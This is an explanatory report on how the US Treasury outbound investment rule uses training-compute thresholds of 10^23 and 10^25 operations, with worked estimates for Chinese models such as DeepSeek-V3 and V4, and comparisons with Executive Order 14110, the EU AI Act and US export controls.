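# Compute thresholds in the US Treasury outbound investment rule compared with other AI compute thresholds

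## What training compute is and how it is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. The United States and the European Union both have laws that impose duties based on this number. Since 2 January 2025, one of these laws has required private American investors who want to buy a stake in a Chinese AI company to ask how many operations the company used to train its model. The investor must report the deal to the US Treasury if the number is above one compute threshold, and the deal is illegal if the number is above a second, higher threshold. Treasury proposed in October 2026 to drop these thresholds, but they stay in force until a final rule replaces them.

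The thresholds are part of a wider outbound investment program, which President Biden created on 9 August 2023 with Executive Order 14105, declaring a national emergency. In an August 2024 notice, reprinted by the Falls Church News-Press (2024), Biden described the threat as the advance of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities. The order names one such country, China, together with Hong Kong and Macau. The concern extended beyond money to the benefits that often accompany American investment, which the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* lists as prestige, managerial help, contacts with investors and skilled people, and easier access to markets and further finance. Treasury implemented the order through regulations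 covering semiconductors, quantum technology and AI (31 CFR Part 850, here "the 2024 rule").

Treasury does not review deals one by one, and when it issued the rule it had no plans to publish a list of companies to avoid. The investor must determine whether a deal is a prohibited transaction, a notifiable transaction (allowed, but the investor must report it to Treasury) or neither. An investor who could have learned a fact through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry" counts as knowing it. The civil penalty for a violation can reach twice the value of the deal. So a venture capital firm in California may need a defensible figure for the training compute of a model in Hangzhou that it did not build.

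### Operations, speeds and powers of ten

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. People often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPs" (the plural) and "FLOPS" (the speed) look alike. Multiplying the speed by the running time in seconds gives the number of operations. For example, a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for one day (86,400 seconds) performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

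The number after the caret in a power of ten counts the zeros, so 10^23 is a one followed by 23 zeros. Each step up multiplies by ten, which makes 10^26 a thousand times 10^23. The machine in the last paragraph would need a little over three years to perform 10^23 operations, the point at which the 2024 rule begins to require a report. It would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, where the rule's general ban begins. Developers reach these totals much faster by running thousands of chips at once. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training.

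### Six operations per parameter per token

Nobody counts the operations of a training run one at a time. For language models, developers and outsiders both use a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that the model reads during training.

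The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which counts the operations needed to train on a single token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, because it needs two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the signals that pass between the model's layers. Together, the two passes take about six operations per parameter for each token.

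Kaplan and colleagues deliberately kept the formula rough. They left out the operations that compare each token with the tokens before it, which are few when the model reads short passages and increase as the passages lengthen. Researchers still use this shortcut. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses it instead of measured chip time, on the grounds that actual operation counts vary with software details and a uniform formula keeps different models comparable.

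The Chinese developer DeepSeek published both inputs for its V3 model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 37 billion parameters active for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of 10^25. Based on compute alone, the 2024 rule would require notification of a covered investment in the developer of such a model but would not prohibit it.

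The first input should include only the parameters used to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few specialised sub-networks while the rest perform no operations. An investor who put 671 billion into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 operations, eighteen times too many, and would reject a deal that the compute threshold allows.

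DeepSeek also published its chip time, which can be used to check the figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training, the first stage, in which the model is trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time. Dividing the FLOP figure by that time gives an average of about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. This is plausible because it is well below the chip's rated peak, and chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. But someone who knew only the chip and the hours would have to guess how far below the peak it ran, and their compute estimate would depend directly on that guess.

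The same calculation works for later Chinese models whose developers have published the inputs. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published them in *Kimi K2* (2025), and DeepSeek again published them for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
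| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The last row puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3 percent below 10^25, and training on about one trillion more tokens would have put it over. The formula is not accurate to 3 percent. DeepSeek also lengthened the passages during training, from about 4,000 tokens to a million, and the computation that Kaplan and colleagues left out begins to matter when passages are long. The estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 is therefore not enough for an investor to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

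If the number of training tokens is unknown, the formula can still be used to calculate how many tokens would bring a model to a threshold. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters. At that size, the estimate passes 10^25 at about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2. An investor can then ask the company whether it trained Kimi K3 on more than about 16 trillion tokens.

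### What the estimate leaves out

The formula covers one pass of one model through one body of text. Developers do much more than that, and some of the omitted work uses far more compute than the rest.

Failed stretches of training probably account for little of these models' training compute. Sometimes a model's error jumps in the middle of a run, and engineers return to an earlier saved copy and continue from there. The operations in the abandoned stretch were still performed, though a token count for the finished run may not include them. DeepSeek had such rollbacks with V4 but not with V3, and it describes the overhead of its eventual fix as negligible.

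Research before the run is a much larger item. DeepSeek's report states that its widely quoted figure of $5.576 million for V3 covers the official training run and excludes earlier research and test runs. Such work can cost more than the run itself. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases its finding on a comparison that includes two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

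Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count. In this later stage, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the ones that scored well. Generating the attempts takes roughly two operations per parameter for every token, and grading them may require running another model. A count of pre-training tokens includes none of this. The omission hardly mattered for DeepSeek-V3, because once pre-training and the extension to longer passages were done, the remaining training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million total chip-hours, less than 0.2%. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a final model on the outputs of more than ten of them. The 33 trillion tokens in the table don't include any of this later training.

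Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, makes it unclear which operations to count. DeepSeek-V3 took some of its reasoning ability from DeepSeek-R1, but its total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations excludes those that produced R1, even though they made V3 better. Synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, raises a similar problem. Moonshot generated large amounts of it to teach Kimi K2 to use software tools, and the formula counts the compute used to train on that text but not the compute used to generate it. Whether a teacher model's training should count towards the student's total is a policy choice that a regulation has to make. For a model as close to the threshold as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that choice may determine whether an American can invest.

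Many developers do not publish the figures needed to calculate training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI multiplies parameters by data where it can, and otherwise works from the number of chips and the length of the training run. For the French model Mistral Large, it used the known cost of training and the rental price of chips. When these methods fail, it fits a curve relating test scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the model's compute from its scores.

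Epoch tested this last method on models with known totals and found that it missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is poor accuracy for deciding whether a deal is legal. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its test scores implied 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the ban's threshold of 10^25. Epoch does not apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because that extra computation raises their scores without adding to training compute. In a list from about mid-2025, Epoch counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believed were below but could not confidently rule out. The 22 included two Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance.

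An investor has one advantage over Epoch because a company looking for money will usually answer an investor's questions. The U.S. Department of the Treasury expects investors to use this advantage. When it judges an investor's inquiry, it considers, among other things, the contractual assurances the investor could have obtained.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Despite these many gaps, training compute has two properties that a legislator would want, and few other quantities have both.

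First, a developer can calculate training compute from its plans before training starts, whereas a model's capabilities can be tested only once the model exists. Developers already do this calculation because it governs their design. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built for a Korean government project, whose developers had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. They worked out how many operations were available and chose the model's design to fit. Using 512 chips for 70 days gives 3.1 billion chip-seconds, so if each chip sustained 10^15 FLOP/s, the total would be 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach for the project's previous model, whose developers budgeted their operations first and then divided them between a larger model and more text.

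The second property is a link to performance. Scaling laws are empirical regularities in how a model's error falls as its size, data and training compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. When compute was divided well between model size and data, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 percent. This pattern held over a hundred-million-fold range of compute. The shape of the network, such as its depth or width, hardly mattered by comparison. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) summarises later research by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) on how best to split a fixed compute budget between parameters and data.

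Training compute appeals to rule drafters because it is a single number that is available in advance and correlates with how well a model predicts text. But a model that predicts text well does not necessarily threaten national security, and how well scaling laws predict such a threat is disputed.

Four legal regimes have based some duty on a count of operations or a processing speed. Treasury's 2024 rule uses training compute to separate the investments that Americans must report from those they may not make. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and therefore carries systemic risk, though the developer can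 rebut this. US export controls apply mainly to hardware, and use a chip's total processing performance (its operations per second, weighted by the bit length of the numbers it processes) to help decide which chips need an export licence.

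## The Treasury rule's compute lines and the proposal to drop them

The 2024 rule's two main compute lines apply to each AI system that a Chinese company develops. US investment in the company must be reported if a system is trained with more than 10^23 operations and is banned if a system exceeds 10^25, even if the company's other systems are small. For systems trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA or protein sequences, the ban begins at 10^24. The lines count both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid them by training with integers.

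The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* describes two tiers, a ban on investment in technologies that pose an acute threat to national security and a reporting requirement for investment in those with a lower risk profile. An AI system can fall into either tier based on its compute or its intended use.

| Test | Report required | Investment banned |
|---|---|---|
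| Training compute, most AI systems | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Training compute, primarily biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^24 operations |
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | System designed for such use, among others | System designed only for such use, or intended for it |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing, control of robots | System intended for such use | No separate test |

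### Tests that ignore compute

In its first outline of the program, Treasury selected AI systems by their intended use alone. It added a compute test in its 2024 draft, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted at the time. The final rule keeps the intended-use tests, which apply at any amount of compute.

Suppose a start-up in Shenzhen uses 10^19 operations to train a small network to steer warehouse robots. That is one ten-thousandth of the reporting threshold, but an American who buys a stake must still report it because the company intends the system to control robots. If the start-up had instead used the same compute to train the network to pick out faces in a crowd for a state security agency, the investment would be illegal.

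Penetration testing is attacking a computer network to find its weak points, usually with the owner's permission, and digital forensics is recovering evidence from devices. Tools for either can help intruders as well as defenders. Commenters asked the U.S. Treasury to separate offensive from defensive uses and to exempt robots used in medicine or cars. Treasury considered but rejected exemptions for direct patient care and for robots with little autonomy because it wanted to see deals in technology with both civilian and military uses.

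Investors also complained that they could not easily tell a system "designed" for military use, which requires a report, from one "exclusively designed" for it, which triggers the ban. The U.S. Treasury replied that they could look at who funds the developer, who its customers are, how far it customises the model, and what data it used for training. It added that the compute line would sometimes make the distinction unnecessary. This is only partly true, because although a model trained with 10^24 operations requires a report whatever its purpose, the investor still has to find out whether the developer intends it for military use, in which case the investment is banned.

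If a developer is on one of several government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, the rule also bans investments that would otherwise only have to be reported.

### How Treasury chose the numbers

The U.S. Treasury's draft rule of 5 July 2024, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), listed three possible compute thresholds for the ban, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, and two lower ones for systems trained on biological data. For the reporting requirement, it listed 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25.

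Several commenters asked for a ban at 10^26 operations, arguing that this would single out the systems most likely to pose an acute threat and match Executive Order 14110. One pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already used 10^25 operations. The U.S. Treasury chose the middle option. It had considered the number, nature and origin of large models at each power of ten from 10^23 to 10^26, the reasoning behind the executive order, and estimates of how compute would grow. It concluded that the ban, at the chosen levels, captured models from a country of concern with a scale and capability that mattered for national security.

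A ban at 10^26 would probably have captured nothing when Treasury published the rule in November 2024. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model past that level was Grok-3, an American model released three months later. Whatever its merits as a marker of danger, the threshold was no use for distinguishing among the Chinese companies that existed at the time.

The U.S. Treasury said it chose 10^23 operations as the reporting threshold by looking at how many publicly known Chinese models each of the three options would cover. It described that level as the lower end of the large models released so far. No commenter had expressed a preference among the options. According to Treasury's summary, one commenter objected to using floating-point operations per second to measure risk, but that unit measures speed, while the AI thresholds count total operations.

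The 10^23 threshold indicates where a model would have ranked by compute among Chinese models in 2024. Treasury did not derive it from a test showing that a dangerous ability appears at that level. This suits the reporting tier, which is meant to show officials where American money is going and to inform later policy. It is a weaker basis for the ban, where a factor of ten in compute decides whether a deal is legal.

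Commenters argued more about the compute line for models trained on biological data. One asked for 10^24, which Treasury adopted. Another wanted these models to face only a reporting duty, arguing that the link between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive and that much of the life sciences relies on open research. A third wanted to leave biological data to a separate regulation. Treasury answered that its lines covered models trained primarily on biological data that came from a country of concern and had implications for national security.

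Treasury also expected the compute thresholds to become outdated. The 2024 rule directs the Treasury Secretary to reassess them periodically with the Commerce Secretary and other agencies, and Treasury said it would watch for better measures of AI capability than compute. It did not expect to apply changed thresholds to investments already made. One commenter proposed a further test for the computing clusters needed to train frontier systems, with a minimum network speed and a calculation of maximum capacity. Treasury put that off, saying it needed more time to work out how to avoid covering clusters that serve ordinary commercial customers.

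### Whose operations count

A company could try to stay under a compute threshold by building a large system out of small ones. A commenter raised this, and the U.S. Treasury answered that the thresholds refer to the combined compute needed to train the whole system. For a system made of several pre-trained models, the investor adds the compute used to train each model and the compute used to join them.

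Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^24 operations to train a language model, 3 × 10^24 to train an image model and 2 × 10^24 to train the two to work together as an assistant that can read text and images. Each figure alone would require only a report, but the total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the ban applies.

The same principle covers the transfer of knowledge from one model to another, as in distillation. Here the investor must count the training of both models. In a second hypothetical, a company trains a small student model on the outputs of a large teacher:

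1. The student's own training took 5 × 10^23 operations. On that figure alone, an investor would have to file a report.
2. The teacher's training took 2 × 10^25 operations.
3. The total is 0.05 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 2.05 × 10^25 operations.
4. That is above 10^25, so the investment is illegal.

The student's own training makes up about 2 percent of the total compute. A company could do that training cheaply on rented chips and still fall in the prohibited tier. There is a case for counting the teacher's compute, since the student may have picked up much of the teacher's ability, and distillation would otherwise be an easy way around the ban. But the investor then also needs a figure for the teacher, which may belong to someone else. If the teacher is a closed American model whose developer publishes no training figures, the Chinese company may not know the number either.

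The commenter had also asked about compute used to generate inputs for a system, which would seem to include synthetic training data. In its reply, the U.S. Treasury gave examples of combined models and of knowledge transfer, but none of generated data. It is hard to tell from these examples whether an investor should treat training on such data as a transfer of knowledge and add the compute used to train the model that generated it. It is also unclear how to count compute when the teacher and student models were built from the same pre-trained model, since adding both totals in full would count the shared part twice.

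### Fine-tuning for a company's own use

Many Chinese companies never train a model from scratch and instead adapt one that somebody else has released. Under the 2024 rule, a company "develops" a system if it substantively modifies it, including by extending its performance, giving it a new purpose or removing its safeguards. Routine maintenance does not count.

The U.S. Treasury added an exception for a company that customises, configures or fine-tunes (briefly trains further on specialised data) another developer's model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use. Such work does not by itself bring an investment in the company under either tier. The exception does not apply if the purpose is military, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or if the company is making digital forensics tools, penetration testing tools or controls for robots. That list does not include cybersecurity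 in general, so the exception covers a bank adapting a model to defend its own network, but not to run practice attacks against it.

The exception does not cover a company that sells its adapted model. If the original model took 2 × 10^25 operations and the company's changes are substantive, the company has developed a system derived from another one, and the U.S. Treasury expects the investor to count the operations used for both. On that reading, American investors can be barred from investing in a start-up because of the model it started from, even if the start-up itself used only a few rented chips.

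### What the investor must find out

Investors must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry," and this duty determines how much of this arithmetic they have to do. The U.S. Treasury declined to write a checklist and judges each inquiry on all the circumstances. Commenters warned that Chinese regulations or privacy concerns could stop a company from answering. Treasury acknowledged that checking foreign companies can be difficult but kept the standard.

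Under the rule, an investment is not covered if the investor inquires properly and still does not learn that the company's model is over a compute line. If the investor later learns that the model was over the line at the time of the deal, the investor must notify Treasury. The inquiry normally concerns the parties to the deal, but an investor may sometimes have to look beyond them, for example to find out who owns the company.

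A company can also cross a compute line between two steps of the same investment. Suppose an American fund buys a convertible note, a loan that it may later exchange for shares, from a developer whose largest model was trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. The fund files a report. A year later the developer finishes a model at 2 × 10^25, and the fund can no longer convert the note. A commenter asked for a safe harbour for such cases. The U.S. Treasury refused, saying that conversion makes the fund a shareholder, with the contacts and expertise that shareholders bring, and that an exemption would open a loophole. It suggested that investors obtain assurances about the company's future activities before they buy, which for an AI developer means a promise about how large its next model will be.

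### DeepSeek-V3 and its successor

DeepSeek-V3's main training run, at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, falls in the reporting tier. Under the knowledge-transfer rule, the investor also has to count the training of DeepSeek-R1, the source of some of V3's reasoning ability. V3's run is 6.7 × 10^24 operations below the ban's threshold, so the ban would apply only if R1's training had taken more than about twice as much compute as V3's run. An investor could ask DeepSeek whether it did.

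DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which is 3 × 10^23 below the 10^25 threshold. Treasury's counting rule also requires including the later training of the specialist models behind it. If that training took more than about 3 percent of the compute used in the main run, investing in DeepSeek would be illegal based on compute alone.

### The proposal of October 2026

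The 2026 proposal would make all of this counting unnecessary. It would ban investment in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", or SI system, which is the current administration's term for an AI system of any ability. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) contrasts this with the present rule, under which some AI investments need only be reported. Investments in DeepSeek-V3's developer and in the maker of the warehouse robots, which must now be reported, would be banned. The ban would also cover investment in a company whose only model is a photo filter trained with 10^20 operations, which today is allowed without a report.

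The proposal implements the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which gave the program a basis in statute. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. According to White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*, new regulations are due within 450 days. That period ends on 13 March 2027.

The COINS Act apparently left Treasury free to keep, move or drop its compute lines. According to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), a Newsroom America report based on Treasury's announcement, the act authorises the Secretary to set technical parameters for what Americans must report and what they may not fund in five sectors, including AI. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the act's prohibited category is limited to "advanced" technology for semiconductors, but the firm's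 summary shows no such limit for AI systems.

The proposal, U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), starts from Congress's view that American money should not help a foreign adversary modernise its military, build a surveillance state or abuse human rights. That is a reason to restrict investment, but it does not explain dropping the two tiers, which rested on much the same concern.

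Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* attributes the change more specifically to AI progressing too fast for any single benchmark to pick out the advanced models. This is the research firm's interpretation and should not be attributed to Treasury, but it is plausible because Treasury predicted in 2024 that the numbers would need to change. It explains why a fixed number would go out of date, but not why Treasury would ban everything instead of updating the number, as the 2024 rule already provides, or using a different measure. Banning everything also gives up Treasury's stated 2024 goal of not covering companies whose AI is only for consumers or other harmless civilian uses.

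Rhodium Group describes the new definition of an SI system as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The 2024 definition was also broad, covering any software, hardware or tool that operates even partly by AI, but the compute lines and the tests of use kept most of those products out of the rule. Without them, coverage depends on the definition, and investors will probably find it hardest to determine whether a company develops AI or merely uses it.

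Other parts of the proposal would widen the rule's reach. They would add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern. They would also cover companies that a Chinese person can direct by contract or otherwise, and companies whose main business is in China even if their headquarters are elsewhere. Rhodium Group connects this last change with Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore and took money from the American firm Benchmark Capital. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that the rule would apply only above $50,000 and would leave out many financial investments, including stock purchases.

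Under the existing system, the U.S. Treasury received only about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months, from venture capital firms, asset managers, banks and individuals. This total does not show how well the 10^23 line worked, because it includes semiconductor investments and some of the AI deals may have required a report because of the system's use. Treasury was also watching for investments that were potentially prohibited or had not been reported. A flat ban would end most of the information the government gets from AI notifications, because investors do not file reports on deals they are forbidden to make.

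Early reactions dealt with the proposal as a whole rather than the compute lines. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal showed markets that Washington was tracking where American capital goes. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, expected investors to need more substantial compliance programs.

The public can comment until 7 December 2026. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the new rules would not be retroactive. Until they are final, a fund that wants to invest in a Chinese developer still has to establish whether the developer's models were trained using more than 10^25 computational operations.

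## How the lines in Executive Order 14110, the EU AI Act and US export controls differ

Treasury's rule makes an American investor responsible for a training compute figure that only the Chinese developer knows with certainty. The other regimes put the duty on someone with better access to the relevant information, either the developer that plans the training run or the exporter that can read a chip's specifications.

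| Regime | What it measures | Who has the duty | What crossing the line triggers | Who can change it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury's 2024 rule | Training operations: 10^23 and 10^25 (10^24 for biological data) | US investors | Report, then ban | Treasury | In force; replacement proposed |
| Executive Order 14110 | Training operations: 10^26 (10^23 for biological data); cluster speed: 10^20 per second | US developers and cluster owners | Report | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
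| EU AI Act | Training operations: 10^23 and 10^25 | Developers offering models in the EU | Documentation, then risk management | European Commission | In force |
| Model-weights control (ECCN 4E091) | Training operations: 10^26 | Exporters of closed models | Export licence | Commerce Department | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| Chip control (ECCN 3A090) | Chip speed weighted by bit length, and chip area | Exporters of chips | Export licence | Commerce Department | In force |
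| Remote-access rule | Combined chip performance: 12 million TPP | Exporters and data centres | Export licence | Commerce Department | In force since November 2026 |

### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from private industry. A company had to report to the Commerce Department if it was training, or intended to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The reports had to cover the training, the results of safety tests, and how the company protected the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it.

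The order also required owners to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At that peak, such a cluster would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations.

These numbers applied only until the Commerce Secretary defined the technical conditions, which the order told the Secretary to do and to update regularly. Commerce proposed a regulation for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26, came out a month later. The order may therefore never have covered a publicly available model, though it also applied to training runs still in progress.

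The United States required only a report from its own developers at 10^26 but banned investment in Chinese developers at 10^25. The stricter measure therefore had the lower threshold, the reverse of the order within Treasury's own rule. The two thresholds applied to different groups of companies. American developers were ahead, and some commercial models had already passed 10^25, so a reporting threshold there would have covered products already on sale. The order's drafters probably wanted reports on the next generation of models, while Treasury needed a threshold that Chinese developers might actually cross.

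Setting a line too low also has different effects under the two kinds of rule. A low reporting line burdens domestic companies that the government wants to succeed. American investors lose some deals if the investment line is low, but the rule is meant to deprive Chinese companies of their money and contacts. The tenfold gap is therefore poor evidence that officials thought a Chinese model was ten times as dangerous as an American one of the same size.

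For biological models, Executive Order 14110 instead set a lower threshold than Treasury's ban. The order required a report at 10^23 operations, a tenth of the level at which Treasury bans the investment and the same level at which Treasury requires a report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both kept the 10^26 figure.

### The EU AI Act

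Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Treasury's rule and Executive Order 14110 also count integer operations, which Article 51 does not mention. The EU threshold applies to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, free or paid, wherever the developer is based. A Chinese developer with European users therefore has to count the operations used to train its own models.

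A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore expects developers to estimate total training compute before a large pre-training run begins. Once a model has systemic-risk status, its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

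A developer can rebut the presumption by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its status, and the developer can later ask for a reassessment. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using criteria such as its test results, the kinds of input it handles and its number of business users. Treasury's rule has no equivalent rebuttal, so an investor can't make a prohibited deal lawful by showing that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations performs badly.

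Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, makes that necessary. It would do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The presumption still begins at 10^25. The duties for new models started on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

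The guidelines added a lower number, 10^23, to help developers decide whether they have a general-purpose model. A model above it normally qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even at 10^24, because its task is too narrow. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk.

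Treasury's reporting threshold is also 10^23 operations. Treasury chose it by counting Chinese models, while the European Commission started from the Act's description of a general-purpose model as having at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the usual formula for training compute, a one-billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

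#### What the EU counts

The Act's preamble (recital 111) adds up the computation used in all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines leave out purely diagnostic work, such as running tests on a finished model. Developers may calculate the total from the chips and their running time or from the model's size and its data, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose main run took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, that margin gives a range of about 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25.

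The EU AI Act and the Treasury rule differ sharply on distillation. The Treasury rule adds the compute used to train the teacher model to the compute used to train the student. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act mentions generating synthetic data, which includes a teacher writing text for a student, but it does not mention the teacher's earlier training. The natural reading is that a developer counts the operations the teacher performs to write the text, but not those used to train the teacher.

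The student model described earlier took 5 × 10^23 operations to train and exceeds the threshold for Treasury's ban once its teacher is counted. If the teacher has 200 billion active parameters and generated one trillion tokens, doing so took 4 × 10^23 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. On this reading, the EU total is 9 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. The developer would have no duty to notify the Commission based on compute alone, but the Commission could still designate the student for its capabilities.

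The regimes also treat companies that adapt someone else's model differently. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A start-up that used 10^23 operations to adapt a model trained with 2 × 10^25 would be far below that threshold of about 6.7 × 10^24. Treasury would also count the operations used to train the original model, so its investment ban could apply.

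### The short-lived control on model weights

US export controls, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), have mostly restricted hardware, but for a short time they also included a training compute threshold. A week before President Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added a new entry to the control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. It covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private.

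The US export control covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would have refused applications by default, according to *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and global AI diffusion* (Lowell, Rodriguez-Johnson and colleagues, 2025). An exception allowed exports to users in 18 allied countries. The control also applied to some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

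Two exemptions made this threshold different from the others. It did not apply to open-weight models of any size, since anyone can already download them. It also did not apply to a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations if that model was less powerful than the best open-weight model. The effective threshold would have risen with each stronger open-weight release, without officials having to change the number. But applying the second exemption would have meant comparing the capabilities of two models, which a simple count of operations is supposed to avoid.

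Most of the rule's duties were to start on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, so exporters never had to comply. ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Chips and total processing performance

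The hardware controls have lasted longer. ECCN 3A090 classifies advanced chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each value. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers:

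989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

US export controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of each operation. If a chip does twice as many operations per second at half the bit length, its TPP stays the same. Without this weighting, the chip's classification would depend on which number format the exporter chose to quote.

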